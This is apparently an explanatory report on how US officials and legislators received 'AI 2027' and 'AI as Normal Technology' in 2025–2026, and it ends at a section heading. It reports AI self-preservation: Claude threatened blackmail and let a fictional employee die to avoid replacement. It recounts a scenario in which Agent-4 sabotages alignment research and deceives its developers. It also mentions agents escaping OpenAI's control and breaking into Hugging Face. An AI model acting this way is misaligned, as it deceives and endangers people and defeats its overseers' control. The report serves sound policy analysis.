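# How policymakers received "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology", 2025–2026

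## April 2025: what the two works said and what each implied for governments

Two works published eleven days apart in April 2025 gave governments opposing pictures of the AI future they should prepare for. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagined, month by month, how AI systems could take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass the people who built them. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that AI will spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did, and that societies can govern it by ordinary means. US officials, legislators, think tanks and security analysts took up both works while debating chip exports to China, state AI laws and the duties of AI developers.

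Much of the disagreement concerns two terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI means AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, though definitions vary. Some require a single system that can perform every economically valuable task, while others require much less. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

### The AI 2027 scenario

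Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, wrote "AI 2027" with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who turned the material into a readable story. They started from the present and wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over several times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Alexander summarized the forecast in his Astral Codex Ten announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, then break from that pace in 2027, when they get good enough at coding.

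Lifland explained why coding matters in "AI 2027" to the law professor Kevin Frazier on a Lawfare podcast (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*). AI research takes two kinds of skill, one for choosing experiments and interpreting the results and another for writing the code that runs them. An AI that codes as well as the best human, but faster and cheaper, makes it practical to run experiments that now take too long to program. It also catches bugs before a faulty experiment wastes computing power. If AI systems did the research that improves AI, each improvement would speed up the next and progress would accelerate rapidly. People in the field call this an intelligence explosion.

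In "AI 2027", a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its model Agent-1 to make algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027. By March the company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithmic progress only quadruples, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and other bottlenecks remain. "AI 2027" attributes about half of all AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, so it estimates that AI progress overall roughly doubles in speed. Agent-4, which arrives in September, is better at AI research than any human. With 300,000 copies running, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

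In "AI 2027", the US government gets involved late and mostly through the White House. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute. Officials care most about its uses in cyberwarfare, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. The President's advisers, who come from the tech industry, talk him out of nationalisation, and he settles for extra security requirements in OpenBrain's defence contract. These come too late to stop Chinese spies and hackers from stealing Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, but they do little damage, and both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. After the theft, anyone who proposes slowing down has to explain why that would not hand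 the lead to China, whose AI is only two months behind in the autumn of 2027.

In the "AI 2027" scenario, Congress has little influence until the autumn. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue in a side note that legislators and courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. They also list favours that a friendly White House could do for the company, such as preempting state laws with a federal rule.

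In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The committee has to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4, and the story splits at that decision.

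In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain applies superficial fixes, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, and senior officials come to rely on that successor for advice. American and Chinese AI systems later arrange a sham peace, and in mid-2030 the system that the two countries have jointly adopted kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. To protect the American lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing US companies and move most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. The slowdown is short, and superintelligence still arrives in April 2028.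 Kokotajlo told Frazier that this ending goes very well for most humans but leaves the Oversight Committee in control of the AIs.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say on the scenario's website that the work "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is predictive accuracy, though a reader could easily take the second ending as a plan. In November 2025 they added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, with their median estimates somewhat later, and they have since revised their dates. They still wanted the scenario to have an effect. Lifland told Frazier that society was giving nowhere near enough attention to the possibility of superhuman AI within a few years. The scenario's readers soon included Vice President JD Vance.

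### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies that transformed societies, such as electricity and the internet. They make a descriptive, a predictive and a prescriptive claim: AI today is a tool that people control, it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and governments and companies should treat it as one. Keeping control of it, they argue, requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They present these views as a worldview and as their median expectation, without attaching probabilities.

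The prediction rests on the difference between inventing a technology and its diffusion, which is its spread into products, organisations and daily work. A laboratory can invent a new method quickly, but the economy does not change much until someone builds products with it, people decide to use them, and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go.

Safety is one of these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 applications in which institutions used statistical predictions, such as forecasts of crime or child maltreatment, to make decisions about individuals. Most still used simple, decades-old regression models. A more complex tool for detecting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed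 antibiotics, so the model relied partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

Habits and organisations also limit how fast AI spreads. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The 40% figure counts against the essay's claim that adoption is slow, because personal computers had reached only 20% of people after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that PCs were expensive while chatbots cost little or nothing, and that a fair comparison would count hours of use. They think generative AI may have spread more slowly than PCs on some measures. Their historical evidence is stronger. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around it and changed how they hired and trained workers.

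A third limit is that some systems have to practice in the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but developers needed two decades because practice on real roads puts people at risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument holds however fast AI methods improve, since in their view both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. They accept that AI might one day improve AI without limit. Their main disagreement with the scenario is over whether more capability brings more power. In *AI 2027*, the decisive events, including the sabotage of safety research, happen inside one company and a small circle of officials, and do not depend on the wider economy adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations do not hand important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable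 in lesser ones, and that people working with AI will remain a match for AI alone. The two works disagree about whether OpenBrain's managers would be so careful with China two months behind. The essay also excludes military AI, on the ground that it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, which is a large omission for a defence official.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policies meant to guard against one of two imagined futures can make the other more dangerous. They do not think a compromise will work, and they distrust estimates of the probability of catastrophe because nobody has a record of similar events or a precise model to base them on. They prefer policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, if their own assumptions turn out wrong.

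One such policy is to reduce uncertainty. Governments can fund research on how criminals use AI, require reports on use and failures, and tell researchers what evidence would help them decide. Another is resilience, society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm, whatever its source. Almost anyone should be able to support much of what Narayanan and Kapoor list under resilience: more technical expertise in government, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, whistleblower protection and stronger cyberdefence. They admit that other items, such as encouraging competition through openly released models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would pursue those cautiously and be ready to change course.

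"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation, with limited exceptions. In this debate, nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain or release highly capable AI models, through measures such as licences to build models, bans on releasing their weights and export controls on hardware. The essay argues that enforcement would have to grow ever harsher because the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. It also argues that relying on a few protected suppliers would expose everyone to the same flaws. A 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, summarises the objection as nonproliferation's reliance on "a single chokepoint". The original essay still favours safety regulation by sector, help for workers who lose out, and taxes on AI companies to support journalism and the arts.

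### What a government would do differently

*AI 2027* makes no policy recommendations, so readers must infer its implications for governments from its plot. The most obvious is that governments would have little time to prepare. The superhuman coder arrives a little under two years after publication, and the committee votes seven months later. An agency that waited for clear economic effects before hiring experts would not have them in place by then. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, governments have decades, though the time available varies by sector, and can watch adoption rates and adjust as they learn.

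The two works also suggest different places to intervene. In "AI 2027", everything of consequence passes through a handful of companies, their data centres and the weights of their best models. An official persuaded by it would therefore look to laboratory security, chip controls, inspection of unreleased models and perhaps a treaty with China. "AI as Normal Technology" directs attention to the hospitals, banks and software firms that use AI, and to the targets that attackers use it against. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor would counter AI-written phishing by strengthening email filters and browser protections, because a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or fraud.

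If "AI 2027" is right and a government treats AI as an ordinary product, it may be unable to correct the mistake, because in the scenario's race ending people probably lose their last chance to control AI by the end of 2027. If "AI as Normal Technology" is right and a government acts as though superintelligence were near, it concentrates a powerful technology in a few firms, weakens the defenders who needed access to it, and restricts people's freedom for reasons they could fairly reject. These harms differ in kind, and extinction is worse than an oligopoly, but a government that accepted every precaution for that reason alone would be relying on the kind of probability estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor consider baseless.

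The two positions overlap. "AI as Normal Technology" lists whistleblower protection among its proposals, and in "AI 2027" the public learns of Agent-4 only through a whistleblower. Transparency about the most capable models would serve either position. A legislator who votes for such measures may therefore have learned from one work, both or neither.

### Four grades of influence

That makes influence hard to establish, and the word covers at least four different relations between a work and a policymaker. In a parallel argument, a policymaker reasons as one of the works does but shows no sign of having drawn on it. This is not evidence of influence, because both works expressed ideas that many people already held. In a named use, a policymaker or analyst refers to a work or its authors by name or unmistakably. This shows that they know of the work, but not necessarily that they understand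 it. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent scholarship, called the title "AI as Normal Technology" a "bumper-sticker-worthy catchphrase" and predicted that the essay would be misinterpreted. In a guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reported a surge of interest after OpenAI released GPT-5. They told readers who had been won over by disappointment with that model that they might not have understood the thesis.

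A stronger claim is that a policymaker cited the work as a reason for a decision, in a speech, a memo or the text of a measure. Even then, the policymaker may have already made the decision for other reasons. The strongest claim is that someone changed position because of the work. Showing this requires knowing what the person thought before and after, and why they changed their mind.

Dates alone cannot show that a work influenced a policy. Suppose a senator read *AI 2027* in mid-April 2025 and two weeks later introduced a bill requiring AI companies to protect model weights from foreign spies. Her staff might have drafted the bill in January, after reading a 2024 report on securing model weights from RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon. *AI 2027* cites RAND's work on the same problem, so the similarity between the bill and the scenario would come from a shared source.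 If she then mentioned the scenario in her floor speech, that would be a named use. If she said it was why she had introduced the bill, that would be a stated reason, but the January draft would contradict it.

It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and overlook influence that nobody acknowledged. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) observes that views about what kind of technology AI is often shape policymakers' priorities implicitly. The senator's colleague might have absorbed the scenario from a briefing and changed his vote without ever mentioning it, and only a staff memo or a later interview would reveal that.

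## April to December 2025: Vice President Vance and Congress respond to AI 2027

Seven weeks after "AI 2027" appeared, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat, a conservative *New York Times* columnist, that he had read it. They were speaking at the US embassy in Rome for Douthat's podcast. The previous guest had been Daniel Kokotajlo. In that episode, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) asked him how fast the AI revolution was happening and whether human beings would merge with a machine god or die by their own creation.

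### What Vance told Douthat

Douthat asked Vance how likely an AI-driven economic revolution was during Vance and Trump's time in office. With Kokotajlo's "prophecies of imminent AI-driven doom" in mind, he also asked how much Vance worried about the technology's downsides. Vance addressed the economy first. According to Metacast's machine transcript of the episode, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, he said people in the 1970s predicted that cash machines would put hundreds of thousands of bank tellers out of work, yet the country now has more tellers than it had then, doing slightly different work for pretty good wages. Douthat remarked that this was slow compared with the changes people were predicting for AI, and Vance agreed. He expected truck drivers to spend less time staring at a highway and more on the last mile of delivery, and to earn more for it.

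Narayanan and Kapoor could have given much the same answer, but Vance showed no sign of having read them. He had made a similar point about workers in February, before either work was published.

Vance was more pessimistic about what he called "pretty much everything non-economic". He said young people were already dating less, and he feared that millions of teenagers would come to prefer chatbots designed to hold their attention over other people, who have wants and needs of their own. He also warned that Americans could very soon find themselves without cybersecurity, with their bank accounts no longer safe and their communications crippled by AI-driven interference in space. "I'm worried about this stuff," he said. He had not listened to the podcast episode, but he said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

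Vance gave neither the title nor the author, but the guest was Kokotajlo, so this counts as a named use. Vance did not say that "AI 2027" was the reason for his worry, though a listener might infer this because the remark came straight after the list of cyber dangers and the scenario contains a good deal of cyberwarfare. He also did not say which part of the scenario had struck him, or whether it had added anything to what he already believed.

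Douthat's last question on the subject was whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control in some way short of "the ultimate Skynet scenario". (Skynet is the military computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.) Before Vance could reply, Douthat brought up the arms race as an obstacle. Vance said he did not know. He asked whether China would keep going if the United States paused, and whether Americans would then be "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

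Douthat had asked whether the government was capable of pausing, and Vance left that open. He also put the point about China as a question, so commentators who have quoted his answer as a refusal to pause overstate it. Vance took up the scenario's point that stopping means losing the lead, but he feared a different outcome from Kokotajlo and colleagues. He described only the danger that somebody else's AI would rule Americans. In the "race" ending of "AI 2027", carrying on is just as dangerous as stopping, because the American system serves itself and neither country ends up in control.

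Vance then said that the American government was not equipped to provide full-scale moral leadership on AI but that the Church was, and he looked to the Pope to provide it. He still held this view a year later. Oktay (2026), in *ABD Başkan Yardımcısı Vance, Papa'nın yapay zekayla ilgili uyarılarda bulunmasına "sevindiğini" belirtti*, reported that Vance was glad the Pope had issued an encyclical on AI and had read parts of it and some summaries.

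In the exchange with Douthat, Vance endorsed very little of "AI 2027". He did not predict AGI by 2027 or any other date, and he did not mention AI systems deceiving their developers, the turning point of the plot. He also proposed none of the measures the scenario might suggest, such as tighter security at AI companies or inspection of unreleased models. Douthat did not ask about any of these things, so Vance's silence is weak evidence of disagreement. Still, Vance did no more in the interview than cite the scenario by name.

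### Whether Vance's position moved

The best record of Vance's views before "AI 2027" came out is his speech at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety". He also said that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists his four priorities: making American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias, and pursuing growth that favours workers.

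Even then, Vance conceded that safety concerns should not all "go out the window", which Hodges (2025) quoted with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. He was more categorical about jobs. In a passage reproduced in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*, he said AI "will never replace human beings", and he said industry leaders who talked of replacing workers were missing the point.

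Vance's remarks about bank tellers and truck drivers in the May interview therefore repeat the Paris speech. The list of dangers and the doubt about a pause are new. "AI 2027" might have contributed to either, but so might the setting. In Paris, Vance was lecturing European governments on overregulation, while in Rome he was talking with a columnist about the Pope's concerns, hours after raising some of them with the Pope himself. He could have sounded different in Rome without having changed his mind.

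In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down in making its models more capable. Vance rejected the idea later that week. Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, reported that he called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" and said that Americans should not be scared. Arvinte (2026), in *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”*, reported that he had told the *New York Post* the day before that he saw no evidence AGI would destroy human life. He suspected the companies of wanting rules that would shield them from antitrust law and let them behave like a cartel. He worried much more about a slow, steady intrusion on people's privacy than about killer robots. He still said that the government was willing to work with companies to reduce the risks.

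At an AI summit in Los Angeles that week, Vance instead said that if the companies were building Frankenstein's monster, they should stop and give others the tools to defend themselves against it. According to Antena 3's *Dacă tot creați monstrul lui Frankenstein, opriți-vă*, the *Guardian* treated his willingness to consider that the danger might be real as a break with Trump, who had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The break was narrower than that, because Vance also told Amodei not to come to the government for regulation. He accepted that there might be reason to stop but left the decision to the companies, and "AI 2027" describes a scenario in which companies get that decision wrong.

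His other remarks that month were mixed. On 2 September, Lotz's *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reported his use of the quoted phrase on another podcast. On 30 September, he dismissed the fear that AI would seize nuclear weapons and unleash killer robots, but warned that the most capable models already posed significant cybersecurity risks (IANS, *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, 2026).

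Vance's position changed, though mostly in ways that had no obvious connection to Kokotajlo. On slowing down AI, he went from "I don't know" in May 2025 to a plain no in September 2026. Douthat had asked about an AI that seemed out of control, while the companies were asking for restraint beforehand, but the later answer was still less open. He also became less optimistic about AI's economic effects. He had told Douthat he was optimistic about them, but in the *Post* interview he named greater inequality as one of his two main concerns and argued that the huge disparities of wealth after the Industrial Revolution had helped bring about fascism and communism in Europe. He still did not believe that robots would replace every job.

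Cybersecurity is the only one of Vance's concerns that "AI 2027" could have influenced, because he raised it when he mentioned the scenario in 2025 and again in 2026. By then he had a more immediate reason to worry, because AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped the company's control that summer and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On this evidence, "AI 2027" neither gave Vance a reason for a decision nor changed his position.

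### The objection that AI 2027 encouraged a race

Vance's answer to Douthat was awkward for anyone who hoped "AI 2027" would lead Washington to consider a pause. Vance was the most powerful person known to have read the scenario, and he responded by talking about what China would do if America stopped. On this view, the scenario had served as an argument for faster AI development, even though it described the dangers of a race.

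On a more generous reading, Vance gave some ground by considering a pause instead of dismissing it. For a decade or more, American officials had treated each new technology chiefly as a competition to win against China. The two readings differ over what one could have expected Vance to say, not over what he said. The generous reading is complicated by the fact that Douthat introduced both the pause and the arms race.

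Kokotajlo and colleagues can point to their disclaimer that the scenario recommends nothing. A forecaster who expects two governments to race has to describe the race, and theirs ends with almost everyone dead. This is a fair defence of their intentions, but a weaker answer to the complaint about how people read the work, because much of the plot, starting with the theft of Agent-2, suits a reader who wants to beat China. A hawkish official could even copy one part of the "slowdown" ending, concentrating computing power in one company, without halting anything.

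In a separate interview with the broadcaster Glenn Beck, reported by TheBlaze, Vance put the American lead at twelve months, maybe two years. He said that this was "not very far ahead at all", and that if the Chinese caught up, the United States might never regain its edge. Yet a country that far ahead could slow down for several months and still be in front, whereas the two-month lead in "AI 2027" leaves the Oversight Committee barely any time for safety.

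Still, Vance's response does not show that the scenario encouraged a race. He had already promised in Paris that the United States would stay the leader in AI, and there is no sign that reading the scenario made him keener to race. The evidence supports a weaker charge, that "AI 2027" did not change the mind of someone who already saw AI as a race. Five weeks after the interview, a witness argued against that view before a congressional committee.

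### Two races: the House hearing of 25 June 2025

The House Select Committee on China had advertised its session in a media advisory (2025) as one on securing "America's Edge in the AI Arms Race". The chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, opened by describing a new Cold War with AI at its centre. He had invited the defence strategist Thomas Mahnken, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Mark Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now ran government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

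Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first was for commercial dominance, which would bring an economic, military and geopolitical edge, and he wanted the United States to win it. The second was towards superintelligence, and he described it as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems whichever country built them. For the second, he proposed a classified programme to measure how likely AI systems were to escape control or be used as weapons, and a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

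His written statement, which the U.S. House of Representatives published, was blunter than his spoken remarks. In it, he compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis, wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and raised the possibility of a treaty. When he spoke, he left out the sentence about the race and the word "treaty". He also softened his claim that any nation's superintelligence could mean an existential crisis, changing "not hyperbole" to "might not be hyperbole".

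Members of the House Select Committee on China readily took up the danger of superintelligence. In the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, cited Beall's testimony that superintelligence is among the largest existential threats. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, with consequences for everyone. She also asked whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could produce an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to contend with, which is close to what happens in "AI 2027". Tokuda's time had run out, so she asked the witnesses to answer in writing.

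Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, came closest to the scenario's mechanism when he said he understood that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, perhaps in ways people could not control. He asked where the red line was. Beall drew it at a system that could build itself and its successors. Clark said nobody would want an AI to design its own successor if it very occasionally tried to blackmail people. He was referring to an Anthropic experiment in which its model Claude, facing replacement at a fictional company, threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

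Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, said he suspected that what the committee had heard had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", the remark that people quoted afterwards. He continued, "We have got to win," and asked about the risks of putting data centres abroad. He then asked whether getting safety right might slow the country down. Clark replied that carmakers had enlarged their market by competing on airbags and seat belts, and that AI companies could do the same. Johnson said he wanted to believe it and turned to Mahnken, who agreed that too much attention to safety could slow the country down and doubted that anyone in China was having a similar conversation.

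Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, went further, saying that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century and that America should pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. This was the opposite of Beall's argument, which had divided the race in two so that members could support the commercial part and fear the other. Several members, including Moran, treated the two parts as one race again. Moran accepted the red line on self-improving AI and said almost immediately afterward that the United States had to win.

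Observers sympathetic to Beall noticed both the members' awareness of AGI and their focus on China. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter account from that week, credited the members with an awareness that would have been "unthinkable just months ago", but noted how much the hearing concentrated on China. *Congress Asks Better Questions* quoted the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who called it the most AGI-serious congressional discussion in history, but the commentary also complained of too much obsession with beating China. Representative André Carson's later account of the hearing supports that complaint. In a 2026 opening statement, he recalled that it had made clear how high the stakes of competition with China were, and he warned of censorship and surveillance if Chinese models won, but did not mention losing control in that passage.

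According to the transcript, nobody at the hearing mentioned "AI 2027" or named any of its five writers. Beall's written statement does not mention the scenario either. Speakers named plenty of other sources, so reluctance to cite sources does not explain the omission. Beall cited a think-tank report on chip smuggling, Torres cited an analysis by *Politico*, and Ro Khanna of California cited the work of the economist Daron Acemoglu. Neal Dunn of Florida had been reading Clark's newsletter.

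The members also heard a similar forecast from Clark, who said his company expected that AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. That is, if anything, earlier than the crisis in "AI 2027". A member who left the room thinking that Congress had eighteen months could have got the idea entirely from him. Beall gave no date. He said that nobody knew the timelines, and he attributed the belief in early arrival to a "San Francisco consensus". Some members or witnesses may well have read the scenario that spring, but the record shows a parallel argument with several other clear sources.

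### The AGI Safety Act

At the same hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. He played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines, and called the nightmare scenario a wake-up call for Congress. He also cited a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. He said he was working on the bill because companies should be building safer AI instead of bunkers, and nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, "until we know it is safe".

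Krishnamoorthi gave no further details. A requirement that companies align their systems with human values would be hard to enforce, because someone would have to check that they had done so. Beall told the same hearing that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, and cannot open them up and reason about what is inside. A rule about release would also not have covered the sabotage in "AI 2027", which Agent-4 carries out inside the company.

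Krishnamoorthi explained his decision more openly than most politicians do. He cited a film, a remark about a bunker and the general principle that products should be safe. He did not cite "AI 2027", so his announcement again parallels the paper's argument without being evidence of its influence. Later he questioned Clark about another Anthropic experiment, in which an AI let a fictional employee die to avoid being replaced.

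### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Khanna had asked Clark whether some high-risk systems should face mandatory third-party checks. At the time, companies voluntarily worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Clark thought a mandate was premature. He said government and industry first had to agree on what the tests should be, ideally within a year.

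On 29 September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days from enactment to set up a programme for testing the most powerful AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Any developer whose systems crossed a set threshold of computing power would have to take part and submit its models before putting them on the market. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasted the bill with the existing patchwork of voluntary commitments and agency guidance.

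Developers would also have to hand over materials on request, potentially including a model's code, weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview*. The penalty for noncompliance would be at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The Energy Secretary would use the results to draw up a permanent framework and send Congress detailed recommendations every year on how to oversee advanced AI.

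The sponsors gave their reasons in a "sense of Congress" at the start of the bill, writing that rapidly advancing AI brought opportunities along with significant risks to national security, public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and healthy labour markets. Briefly's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* described Hawley as a critic of the technology companies' overreach who wanted the government to verify that fast-growing AI products were safe and worked as intended. These reasons go well beyond the dangers in "AI 2027", and the sponsors did not cite the scenario among them.

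The bill overlaps only loosely with the scenario. If officials in "AI 2027" had been able to demand a model's weights, they would not have had to depend on OpenBrain's demonstrations and a leaked memo. A test before sale would have helped less, for the same reason that it would not have caught Agent-4 under Krishnamoorthi's proposal. A closer precedent is the testing programme that Beall urged on the House committee in June, although he wanted his to be classified and did not mention daily fines. There is no evidence that Hawley or Blumenthal took the idea from him or from "AI 2027". Several people had already concluded that the government should examine powerful models itself, and the senators appear to have reached the same view independently.

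Practical objections came from Chemical Facility Security News, a trade blog that covers security rules for chemical plants. Its *Review* (2025) pointed out that the bill provided no new money and gave the Energy Department no formal power to regulate AI developers. But the writer argued that a duty to supply information, backed by such fines, amounted to "a de facto regulatory scheme", and was certain that it would grow into an active one.

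The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day the two men introduced it. The committee had taken no further action by the end of 2025, and the bill was still there in June 2026. In March 2026 the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was circulating a much broader draft that included the bill's central idea and also dealt with children's online safety and AI companions. One of its titles contained an "Advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" and would require developers to participate and penalize those that refused.

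## July 2025 to February 2026: the White House rejects imminent AGI

On 23 July 2025, four weeks after the House hearing, the White House published *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*. President Trump had ordered the plan in January, ten weeks before "AI 2027" came out, so neither work can have prompted it. He assigned it to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the national security adviser, and David Sacks, a technology investor who advised him on AI and cryptocurrency. Within weeks of the plan's release, Sacks and another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, were saying publicly that predictions of a rapid leap to AGI had proved wrong.

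### The AI Action Plan

Kratsios explained the plan a week later at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure and exports, according to the transcript, CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). Much of it is about getting people to use AI. Regulators would stay in charge of AI in their own fields, so the Food and Drug Administration would handle AI-powered medical diagnostics and transport officials would handle self-driving cars. American companies would sell foreign governments complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, with help from development banks that were more used to financing ports and aircraft.

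The plan also calls on the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to invest in test beds, where researchers try out AI systems in realistic settings. Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, asked about these at a House hearing in January 2026 (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). Narayanan and Kapoor had named the need for real-world practice as one limit on how fast AI can spread, and test beds are a way to ease that limit.

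The infrastructure measures fit either picture of the future. Kratsios wanted faster permits for data centres and power plants, and more workers to build them. The head of a company working on Stargate, a huge data centre project in Texas, had told him the company was flying in electricians from more than 40 states. Even gradual adoption of AI by hospitals and small businesses would require some of this construction, while a government that expected something like OpenBrain would want as much of it as possible.

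Fewer of the measures prepare for dangerous capabilities, and those that Kratsios discussed mostly concern what people might do with AI. Government experts would test whether models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the kind of test Kratsios described, biologists who know a particular danger well question a model and try to get it to produce something harmful. He thought the government was well placed to help because its national laboratories employ such experts. But he thought the method was slow and hard to standardise, and he wanted CAISI to develop better ways to measure what models can do. The plan also includes better protection of critical infrastructure against cyberattacks and stricter enforcement of the controls on advanced chips.

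Narayanan and Kapoor could support most of these measures, apart from the chip controls. Testing for weapons risks gives a government evidence, and stronger cyberdefence is the kind of resilience they recommend. Someone persuaded by "AI 2027" would also want the tests, but would be more interested in whether a model was deceiving its developers or speeding up the work on its successor. When Kratsios was asked about weapons, he talked about existential risk, as though the two were the same subject. He accused the Biden administration of being "manically obsessed" with it. He said it was an important point in the new plan but "not front and center", one of about 90 subjects in a 30-page document.

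Kratsios reasonably criticized one of the earlier safeguards. The Biden administration had required developers to tell the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and he said that more than 33 models had already passed that limit. A fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly when computing power grows this fast. But that is a reason to update the threshold, and it has little bearing on whether the government should know about the most powerful models before their release.

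The administration was also weakening the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI and which it relied on for much of this work. At the January hearing, Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, said the 2026 budget cut NIST's funding by $325 million and eliminated 500 jobs from its laboratory programme. Graham Brookie, who assessed the plan with Herr and other colleagues for the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, had asked in July whether the government would have enough expertise and money left to carry out what it had promised.

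In the same collection, Trey Herr, who runs the council's work on cybersecurity policy, made the most direct comparison with the normal-technology essay. He wrote that the first pillar offered ideas "grounded more in AI as a normal technology". He did not name Narayanan and Kapoor, but the phrase is almost exactly their title and he was writing three months after they published, so he probably knew the essay. His remark does not show whether the people who drafted the plan knew it too.

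Herr complained instead that the White House kept talking about a race without saying what the finish line was. He compared it to the race between Britain and Germany to build bigger battleships before the First World War, in which industry helped to set the terms and spending drifted away from what national security required. In "AI 2027", the finish line is superintelligence, but Kratsios told the CSIS audience that winning meant having the whole world run on American technology. When his interviewer pointed out that the space race had offered clear milestones and asked what he would measure, he said he would track how long it took a builder to get from an application to "shovels in the ground".

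### Sacks's case against a rapid take-off

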